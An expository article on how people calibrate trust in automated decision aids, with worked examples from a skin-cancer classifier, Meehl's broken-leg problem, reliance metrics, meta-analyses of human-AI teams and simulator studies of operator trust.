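# Calibrating trust in automated decision aids: what a person must know about a machine's design to judge its blind spots

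## What calibrated trust means and what a predictive model can miss

An automated decision aid gives a person a score, an alarm, a classification or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospital doctors use aids that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, pilots use aids that warn of engine trouble, and staff at child-protection hotlines use aids that score incoming reports. None of these aids is always right, so a person gets the most out of one by following it where it is reliable and overruling it where it cannot account for something important. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied how well people do this since the 1970s, and much of their work is known as research on trust calibration.

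In a hypothetical skin check, a doctor must decide whether to send a patient for a biopsy. The screen shows a close-up photograph of a mole, a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, which points strongly to that dangerous skin cancer, and a reliability score of only 11 out of 100. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explainable AI, reports an online study with 418 people in the United Kingdom, and both scores come from one of its screens. The participants were members of the public, not doctors, and they rated how far they trusted each prediction.

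The doctor relies on the aid if she refers the patient because of the 98, and overrides it if she sends the patient home despite that number. The right choice depends on whether the aid handles this sort of case well. To judge that, she needs some picture of how the aid works and when it fails, which psychologists call a mental model.

### How developers build a predictive model

Most current aids contain a predictive model. This is a formula, sometimes with millions of adjustable numbers, that developers fit to past cases and apply to new ones. Developers first choose the inputs, the facts about each case that go into the formula. The skin classifier's inputs are the pixels of one photograph, so a mole's growth over the past month or a parent's death from melanoma can change the score only if it leaves some trace in the picture. Developers also choose a target, the outcome the model predicts.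 The skin classifier's target is the label on each photograph, melanoma or nevus (an ordinary mole).

The developers then need training cases that record both the inputs and the target. Ventura and colleagues used a classifier based on an existing image-recognition network, EfficientNet-V2-S. Its developers adjusted the network using labelled pictures of melanomas and nevi from the ISIC Challenge, a public collection of skin images. During training, a program repeatedly computes the network's output for a batch of pictures, compares it with the labels and changes the network's adjustable numbers to reduce the error.

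For each new picture, the classifier outputs a single number, which the study scaled from 0 to 100. On pictures that the developers had kept out of training, it reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.9548. This means that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen nevus about 95 times in 100.

Someone must turn the score into a recommendation by setting a threshold above which the screen shows a warning or the clinic refers the patient. With a lower threshold, the clinic finds more melanomas but also sends more healthy people for biopsy.

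The reliability score is calculated separately. It measures how consistently, layer by layer, the network's internal response to the new picture matches its responses to the nearest training pictures. So a photograph with scores of 98 and 11 gets a decisive output from the classifier but differs greatly from the pictures used to train it.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that applied work on trust between people to machines. Trust is the user's attitude that the aid will help achieve the user's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the user could come to harm. Reliance is the user's act of following the aid's output.

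Lee and See linked the two with a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the aid shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in his own skill also affect whether he uses it. People may also follow advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

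*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation. Self-reports thus accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which makes a questionnaire a weak substitute for watching what people do.

In an older experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, students performed a simplified flight task with a monitoring aid that gave correct directives 94% of the time. On average they estimated its accuracy at about 82%, and they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Yet when the aid and the gauges conflicted, they followed the aid more often than not. They underrated the aid and still deferred to it, which is striking even though an estimate of accuracy is a belief and not yet trust in Lee and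 See's sense.

Skitka and her collaborators called this pattern automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a doctor sends home a patient with an obvious melanoma because the score was 4. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice although contrary evidence was available, as when a surgeon operates because the score was 98, although a benign biopsy report was on the desk.

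The usual terms for the wider failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished misuse of automation, or overreliance on it, from disuse, or neglect of automation that would have helped. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. These terms describe what happened but do not explain it. Alberdi (2009) warned that a term like "over-reliance" can mislead people about why a problem was missed, and that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all of the causes.

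### What trust can rest on, and how well it can fit

Lee and See divided the information on which a user can base trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does, chiefly its record of reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithm suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. For the doctor, performance is the AUC of 0.95 and whatever she has seen for herself. Process is comparing one photograph with patterns from earlier ones, and purpose is telling melanomas from ordinary moles.

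People also infer one sort of information from another. A doctor who has watched the aid succeed a hundred times will tend to conclude that its method is sound. That conclusion is reasonable for similar cases, but not for a patient who differs from the first hundred in a way that matters to the method. Lee and See drew on studies of trust between people to argue that trust with several bases is fairly stable, while trust with only one can be volatile.

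They then described how trust can fail to fit the machine. Calibration is the match between a person's level of trust and what the aid can do. Overtrust exceeds the aid's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Resolution is how much a person's trust varies with the aid's capability. A doctor has poor resolution if she trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the doctor might trust the melanoma score but disregard the coloured map of influential pixels beside it. With high temporal specificity, her trust would drop for a blurred photograph and recover for the next sharp one.

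Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor specificity. Suppose the doctor expects the classifier to be right nine times in ten, and over a year it is. If she expects the same accuracy on blurred photographs, or on a kind of lesion that the developers left out, her trust is wrong in exactly the cases where an override would help. "Calibrated trust" here therefore means trust that matches what the aid can do, both in general and in the kind of case at hand.

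### Five kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is something relevant to the decision that the model cannot take into account because of how developers built it or how people use it. The table gives five kinds, with examples from the skin check.

| Blind spot | Example | Fact about the design that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing input | The mole has doubled in size since spring, and the model works from a single photograph | The list of inputs |
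| A target that stands in for something else | The training labels record a dermatologist's opinion, while the doctor wants to know what a biopsy would find | What the developers recorded as the outcome, and how |
| Cases unlike the training cases | The patient has basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, and the training pictures held only melanomas and nevi | Where the training cases came from and which ones the developers left out |
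| Faulty input data | The photograph is blurred or too dark | The source of each input, and what the system does when one is missing or wrong |
| A threshold that weighs errors differently from the user | The software flags a lesion at 50, and the doctor would want a biopsy at 5 | The threshold, and the costs and base rate behind it |

The opinion-based labels and the threshold are invented, but the restriction to two kinds of lesion and the trouble with poor photographs are real. Ventura and colleagues told one group of participants that small changes in rotation, blur or brightness may greatly alter the prediction even though the lesion stays the same.

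The reliability score on the doctor's screen covers only part of this list. It drops when a picture differs greatly from the training pictures, which helps with unfamiliar lesions and perhaps with bad photographs. It doesn't account for how the mole has grown since spring, what the labels mean or where the threshold is set. A score of 98 with a reliability of 95 could still be wrong for any of those reasons.

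A good track record doesn't rule out blind spots either. If the developers trained the model on dermatologists' opinions, they probably tested it on dermatologists' opinions too, and the accuracy figure will be high whether or not the opinions were right. Testing on held-out pictures from the same collection has a similar weakness, because the test won't include any kind of lesion that the collection lacks. Information about process and purpose reveals such gaps. A user might discover some of them through experience, but that requires many cases of the same kind and prompt feedback on their outcomes, and rare cases provide neither.

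Schemmer and colleagues borrow from robotics research a distinction between systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can identify, and random errors, which don't. If all of an aid's errors are random, the user should always follow it if it is more accurate than she is on average, and never follow it otherwise. Knowing the aid's design can't improve on that rule, but it can help with blind spots, because they produce systematic errors.

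Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is the true probability *p* of melanoma, *L* is the harm of leaving a melanoma in place, and *B* is the harm of a needless biopsy. A biopsy is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, so the threshold is *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*). That is 50% for someone who considers the two errors equally bad and 5% for someone who considers a missed melanoma 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. These two people can accept every probability from the same model and still disagree about whether to biopsy a patient at 20%. If the screen shows only "flag" or "no flag", they have no way to notice that they disagree.

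How much to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people screened. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occurred because designers ignored the base rate when they balanced false alarms against missed cases. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and an alarm goes off for 95% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Among 100,000 people, it goes off correctly 95 times and falsely 4,995 times, so about 98% of alarms are false. Staff who learn from experience to ignore such an alarm are responding sensibly, but they will also ignore the 95 correct alarms.

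### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. The obvious measure is to count how often people do each. Schemmer and colleagues object that this count mixes up two situations. If the doctor already thought "melanoma" and the aid's output agrees, her final answer matches the advice, but nobody can tell whether she relied on the aid or on herself. They therefore ask each person for a first answer, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. They leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. From the disagreements they compute two ratios:

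Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, among all cases in which the person starts with a wrong answer and receives correct advice.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person ends with the right answer, out of all cases in which they start with the right answer and receive wrong advice.

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Other papers have adopted the two measures, including *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which restates the formulas in full.

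Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. The researchers took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and resist it. That seems generous, because an RSR of 71.87% means that participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice in about 28% of cases, and they gave up a wrong answer for right advice in about 30%. They switched at nearly the same rate whether the advice was good or bad, as people would if they mostly kept their first answer and could not tell the difference. When the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the model most, the gap widened a little, with people switching in about 31% of cases for wrong advice and 39% for right advice.

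The model was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose each person's 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. Participants who stuck to their own judgement were therefore ignoring advice that was no better than chance.

Reporting both ratios matters because one can rise while the other falls. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed influential features, but lowered RSR by between 1.0 and 24.6% compared with no explanation. People followed both good and bad advice more often. A single combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0%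 of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference is well within chance, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

RAIR and RSR compete with other measures of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of the concept and no agreement on how to measure it. The participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, so the results are only indirect evidence about professionals. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that asking people for a first answer is artificial, because in many workplaces the score is on the screen from the start. They add that a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it.

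### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Fifty of the cases are unusual, perhaps because they involve a lesion that the developers left out, and the aid is right in only 20 of them. It is right in 880 of the 950 ordinary cases. A person deciding alone is right 80% of the time in both groups. The table compares four ways of using the aid. The two ratios assume that each case has two possible answers and that, within each group, the person's mistakes are independent of the aid's.

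| What the user does | Right decisions | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every case alone | 800 | 0% | 100% |
| Always follows the aid | 900 | 100% | 0% |
| Decides 50 random cases alone, follows the aid in the rest | 895 | 95% | 5% |
| Decides the 50 unusual cases alone, follows the aid in the rest | 920 | 98% | 30% |

Suppose one user takes over the 50 unusual cases, another takes over 50 cases at random, and each gets 40 right. The aid would have got only 20 of the unusual cases right but 45 of the random ones, so the first user improves on the aid's results while the second makes them worse. The first user also keeps the aid's 880 successes on ordinary cases. Both users step in equally often, so the number of overrides doesn't show which of them is doing well.

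Average accuracy doesn't help the user choose between these policies. An aid whose 100 errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 cases would also be 90% accurate, but no group of cases would be worth taking over. To get from 900 correct decisions to 920, the user has to know that the aid does worse on one group of cases and be able to recognise those cases.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general version of the point for decisions with two options. If a person follows a share *A* of the recommendations and cannot tell right ones from wrong ones, the expected accuracy is *A* × *q* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the accuracy of the aid. This never exceeds *q* for any aid better than chance. With *q* at 90% and *A* at 95%, the expected accuracy is 86%, or 860 right decisions out of 1,000, compared with 895 in the table. Their figure is lower because an override in their model reverses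 the aid's answer, whereas the person in the table judges the case afresh and may end up agreeing with the aid.

The gain of 20 also depends on the user's accuracy in unusual cases, which are often hard for people too. If the user were right in only 40% of them, taking them over would bring no gain. Mistaking ordinary cases for unusual ones also reduces the gain, though only modestly per case. The aid is right in about 92.6% of ordinary cases and the person in 80%, so about one right decision is lost for every eight needless overrides. A user who spots all 50 unusual cases but also mistakes about 158 ordinary ones for unusual is back at 900 right decisions.

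## When to overrule a formula: Meehl's broken leg

The standard example of when to overrule a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined a sociologist whose equation uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion score to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The equation gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Meehl took it as obvious that the sociologist should now abandon the 90% prediction.

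Psychologists call a fact like this a broken-leg cue. It is rare, missing from the model's inputs, and strong enough to justify an override. Meehl's example is also unusually clear, because anyone can see a plaster cast, and a cast keeps nearly everyone, shy or sociable, at home for the evening. The facts that make a doctor or a manager want to overrule a score are seldom so clear, and psychologists have argued ever since about how often people should act on them.

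### How far a new fact should move the forecast

Probability theory has a rule for how much a new fact should change a forecast. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A forecast of 90% is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio of the new fact

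The likelihood ratio is how common the fact is in cases where the event happens, divided by how common it is in cases where it doesn't. Both groups must have the same model inputs as the case being judged. For the professor, that means other academics of his age, field and temperament. Suppose a newly broken leg is 200 times as common among those who stay at home on a given evening as among those who go to the cinema. The ratio is then 1/200. Multiplying the old odds of 9 by 1/200 gives new odds of 0.045, and the probability is 0.045 ÷ 1.045, or about 4%.

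Whether a fact justifies an override depends on the user's threshold for acting. A friend who would save the professor a seat if his chance of coming were above 50% should change her mind only if the ratio is below 1/9, or below 1/99 if the equation had given 99%. In the skin check, suppose the melanoma score is a true probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and the doctor orders a biopsy at 5%, or 1 to 19. A new fact then justifies the biopsy if it is more than about 2.6 times as common with melanomas as with ordinary moles that get the same score. The mole's having doubled in size since spring may well be such a fact.

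The rule mainly deals with missing inputs. It depends on the model's figure being right for cases with the inputs the model used, so it can't correct a forecast for a kind of lesion that the developers left out. If someone typed in the wrong age, the remedy is to correct the age and run the model again. A user whose threshold differs from the software's may have good reason to override it even without a new fact.

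The observer also can't look up the ratio, because if the developers had recorded enough broken legs to estimate it, they could have added broken legs to the inputs. She has to estimate it from what she knows about how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema. Her estimate can be far off without doing harm, since any ratio below 1/9 takes the forecast under 50%. But when a patient seems frailer than his chart suggests, she may not know whether the ratio is 1.2 or 4, and the decision may depend on it.

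### Facts the model already uses

Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a 30% chance of returning within a month, which is odds of 3 to 7. A nurse reads in his chart that he has been in hospital four times this year. She knows that this history is three times as common among patients who return as among those who don't, so she triples the odds to 9 to 7, a probability of 56%. If the hospital arranges home visits for anyone above 50%, she will override the model and arrange them. But tripling the odds is correct only if the two groups she compares, patients who return and patients who don't, have the same model inputs, which is easy to forget.

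But the number of past admissions is one of the model's inputs, so the nurse has counted it twice. Every patient with these inputs has had four admissions, whether or not they later return, so the correct ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 30%. Her observation is true and relevant, so looking harder at the patient won't reveal the mistake. To catch it, she has to know which inputs the model uses.

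Knowing the model's list of inputs is not always enough to decide whether to overrule it. Suppose the nurse instead notices that the patient uses a walking frame, which the model doesn't record. People who need a frame also tend to have more admissions, so some of what the frame indicates is already in the model's data. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 patients who returned to hospital and 1,000 who did not.

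| Group of patients | Share with a frame among those who returned | Share with a frame among those who did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 438 of 1,000 (43.8%) | 148 of 1,000 (14.8%) | about 3 |
| Many earlier admissions | 420 of 700 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Few earlier admissions | 18 of 300 (6%) | 28 of 700 (4%) | 1.5 |

The nurse would again learn a ratio of about 3 from experience on the ward, but among patients with similar admission records the ratio is only 1.5. The correct forecast is about 39%, below the threshold, while hers would again be about 56%.

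So the user has to know both which inputs the model uses and how closely a new fact correlates with them. This gets harder as the number of inputs grows. If the cinema equation also used the step count from the professor's phone, its forecast might already have dropped after the accident, even though "broken leg" isn't one of its inputs. Researchers have run experiments that show users the list of inputs, but the list alone doesn't show how much a new fact overlaps with them.

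### The record of people against formulas

Meehl thought that people mistake ordinary cases for broken legs far too often, and he did not tell the story to encourage overrides. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he allowed an override when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". Every patient is distinctive in some way, so a clinician who wants a reason to treat one as an exception will usually find it.

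Meehl had evidence for this view from about 20 studies, which he reviewed in his 1954 book. The studies compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula weighs it. They covered subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas outperformed the experts, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion*.

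An early comparison of this kind involved psychiatric patients who were about to have shock therapy. An equation predicted the results markedly better than the psychiatric staff did, even though the staff also rated the results at a meeting, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were. The equation's inputs were vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in their daily work. The human observers were therefore useful for gathering information, but the equation was better at combining it.

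Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In a later preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5%. Because the two were about equal in many studies, "experts rarely beat formulas" is a safer summary than the usual "formulas beat experts".

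These studies compare a person with a formula, whereas the user of a decision aid sees the formula's output and might do better than either alone. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) accepted that a clinician could in principle improve on a formula by spotting rare exceptions. But when clinicians were free to depart from the formula, they identified too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. Dawes and his colleagues suggested that clinicians might do better than the formula if they overrode it less often, though they added that nobody had tested this properly.

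Arithmetic makes their finding less surprising. Reversing a yes-or-no recommendation helps only when the recommendation was wrong, so overrides improve overall accuracy only if the aid is wrong in more than half of the cases the user overrides. If the aid is right 90% of the time, she has to find a group of cases in which errors are more than five times as common as usual. A real broken leg easily meets that standard, but a vague sense that a patient is different probably doesn't.

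Expertise may help less than expected. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) found that people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and performed worse as a result. Those who knew more could presumably offer more reasons for each exception.

### Algorithm aversion

People also abandon formulas for reasons unrelated to the case at hand. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played MBA admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates, using facts such as admissions test scores, interview quality and work experience. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data.

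The experiment had two stages. At random, the researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups for the first stage, which involved 15 students:

- The "human" group made their own forecasts and then saw the true results.
- The "model" group saw the model's forecasts and the true results.
- The "model-and-human" group made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well, along with the true results.
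- The control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus for ten more students on their own forecasts or the model's. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In a later experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, and in two online experiments the forecasts were of US state rankings instead of student performance.

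The model outperformed the human forecasters in every experiment. But participants who had seen its forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who excuses his own bad choice of route but stops trusting his GPS when it makes the same one.

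Seeing an aid fail gives people useful information about its accuracy. But participants who saw both the aid's and the human's forecasts also had evidence that the human was worse, and they gave that evidence too little weight.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the finding concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although other writers have stretched it into a general claim that people dislike algorithms. In the 2019 experiments, people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are consistent if users begin with a good deal of trust and then lose too much of it after the first visible mistake.

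Neither result measures how well people choose their overrides. In the MBA experiment, participants had to accept either all ten of the model's forecasts or none, so nobody could use the model for ordinary students and overrule it for an unusual one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This gives an organisation a separate reason to permit small overrides, which may add little accuracy but could stop staff from abandoning the aid.

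### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a more recent meta-analysis, statistically pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

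People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where people chose among fixed options, as users of decision aids usually do, the second *g* was −0.27.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. On average, the combination beat both when the people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Organisations often install an aid because it is more accurate than their staff, and for them the second figure is the relevant one.

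An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis includes, shows both patterns with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI. People who spot fake reviews at little better than chance would lack that judgment. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it in their meta-analysis.

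*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later and larger analysis by the same team, uses AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers 420 papers. The 171 comparisons that included AI alone gave a *g* of −0.35 against the better of human alone and AI alone (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This agrees with the earlier result, although the two analyses use almost entirely different studies.

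The new analysis covers only generative AI, such as systems that write text, and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it is weak evidence about a hospital risk score. The automated method may also have introduced errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at the main stages, but they describe this as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading of the 2024 results. They reviewed all 74 papers behind those results and found that a typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Participants were told the right answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 papers, so most had little chance to learn where the AI was weak.

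In their reanalysis, *g* was −0.17 without such feedback and 0.12 with it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations, with a *g* of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. The positive figure rests on only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the original experiments varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those studies may account for the difference.

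Even if they are right, feedback is little help with broken legs, which are too rare to learn from in this way.

### What the person knows and the model lacks

Defenders of overrides can also reply that many of these experiments could not include a broken-leg case, because they gave people no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the same data about each student that the model used. In Cabrera and colleagues' tasks, the person and the AI both worked from the same review or photograph. Someone in that position can override the model only by weighing the same evidence differently, and formulas usually weigh evidence better than people do.

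Berger and colleagues report that Hullman and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that in many experiments on AI advice, including some in the 2024 meta-analysis, even an ideally rational participant had no way to identify the right answer. It makes little sense to blame people for poor judgement on such a task.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. In the bird task, people knew nothing about the photographs that the AI didn't, yet people with AI did much better than either alone, presumably because they made different mistakes. So people can improve on a model's results without extra information. Rich information doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews with the patient, where one might expect a broken leg to come to light.

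Field studies of working people provide a better test, because staff often have information that the software lacks. Firms commonly give this as their reason for letting managers override the software. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested that reasoning at a car parts retailer. The overrides reduced profit overall, though the effect varied by product, and the researchers concluded that firms should reconsider how much they gain from allowing overrides.

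Research on a retailer that sells to other businesses gives a clearer idea of where people add something to a formula. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2019) modeled each salesperson's pricing by relating past price margins to facts the salesperson could see at the time, such as material cost, order size and the client's identity. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. The resulting formula applies the salesperson's usual policy the same way every time.

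The researchers then compared the model's prices with the salespeople's in a live experiment. The model's prices earned more in most cases, according to *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a thesis from the same project. Human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

The model learned only from the salespeople's past decisions, so its advantage on ordinary orders probably came from consistency. On unusual orders it had few decisions to copy, while the salesperson could still ask questions and think it through. This is close to the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where the best policy was to follow the aid in ordinary cases and take over in the 50 unusual ones. The policy is easier to follow here than it would be in a hospital, because a salesperson can recognise a new client or a rare product without studying the model.

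Knowledge that seems private to the person overruling a formula may be information the firm already holds. Columbia Business School's *dealing data* describes a company that let local staff depart from its list prices. Researchers calculated that using the company's existing information to set a separate price for each market could have raised profits by up to 27% over what the staff's discretion achieved. Although this was a calculation and not a trial, it suggests that frequent overrides may sometimes be a sign that the formula is too coarse.

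People can also disagree with a system because they are pursuing a different target. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied store managers who changed the orders that an automatic system proposed. The managers considered in-store handling costs and the extra sales that better-stocked shelves might bring, both of which the system's calculations left out. An analyst who judged the managers only by the system's target would count some of their sensible changes as mistakes. The same problem affects any study that scores overrides on a single outcome, including profit.

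The evidence from courts is less favourable to human discretion. Bushway and colleagues (2012) examined sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. But for violent offences they gave lighter sentences when the recommendation was mistakenly low, even though they had the facts of the case. Albright (2019) studied risk scores for defendants awaiting trial and found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A judge may override a formula because of prejudice rather than extra information, and a count of overrides doesn't distinguish the two.

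Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova review several of these field studies in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They also found a more encouraging pattern at a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had distorted it. The staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

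## Pilots and plant operators in simulators

Like the hotline staff, people in the simulator experiments of the 1990s usually had something to check the machine against, such as a gauge or a weather map. The experimenters also chose when the machine would fail, so they could track trust before and after a failure and count how often people noticed one. This is hard to do in a hospital or a real cockpit.

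### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, asked people to run a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, heating it enough to kill germs without spoiling it. The operators controlled a pump that fed in raw juice, a pump that supplied steam, and a heater. They could set each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch between the two as they worked. They were trying to pasteurise as much of the raw juice as possible. They also rated their trust in the system over the course of the runs.

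Lee and Moray then introduced a fault that made the juice pump deliver a different amount of juice than its setting called for. The fault appeared briefly at first and later came back for a series of runs. Trust dropped when the fault appeared, then recovered gradually over several runs once the pump worked again. During the longer fault, trust began to recover while the pump was still faulty, probably because the operators had learned to compensate.

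To describe this pattern, Lee and Moray fitted what they called a trust transfer function, using statistical methods for data recorded over time. In outline it is:

trust now = a share of earlier trust + effect of the plant's performance − effect of faults

An operator's trust depends on performance and faults in the previous run as well as the current one. It recovers slowly after a fault because part of it carries over from earlier runs. In an invented example, an operator's trust is normally 8 out of 10, a fault lowers it to 5, and 60% of any shortfall carries over to the next run. Her trust is then 6.2 after one good run, 6.9 after two and 7.4 after three. If someone has repaired the pump, she trusts it too little during those runs. But a single good run is weak evidence of a repair, so some delay is sensible.

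Operators' use of the automatic controllers depended on more than trust. Lee and Moray proposed that operators weigh their trust in the controller against their confidence in running the plant by hand. On this account, an operator who distrusts the controller may still leave it on because she has even less confidence in herself. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis on the same kind of simulated plant, tracked operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence, along with their choices, across four experiments.

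Muir and Moray (1996), who also used a simulated pasteurisation plant, found a strong link between operators' trust in automation and their use of it, with operators taking over by hand when they distrusted it. When one function of a component performed badly, operators came to distrust its other functions, but not separate components. This is a reasonable guess about design, since two functions of one pump controller probably share parts and two separate controllers may not. The guess is wrong if the separate controllers depend on the same faulty sensor, and operators can learn about that shared dependence only by knowing how the plant is built.

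In the same experiments, trust rested first on faith, the belief that the machine will cope with situations the operator hasn't yet seen, then on dependability, and only later on the predictability of what the machine did, an order that seems backwards. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. If the replication is right, new users base their trust largely on what they have watched the machine do, and they can learn little about its blind spots that way.

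Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Less monitoring saves effort while the machine works, but it gives the operator less chance of seeing the machine go wrong.

### Missed failures when people are busy

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice the failures of a machine they are supervising. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand and managed the fuel supply while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

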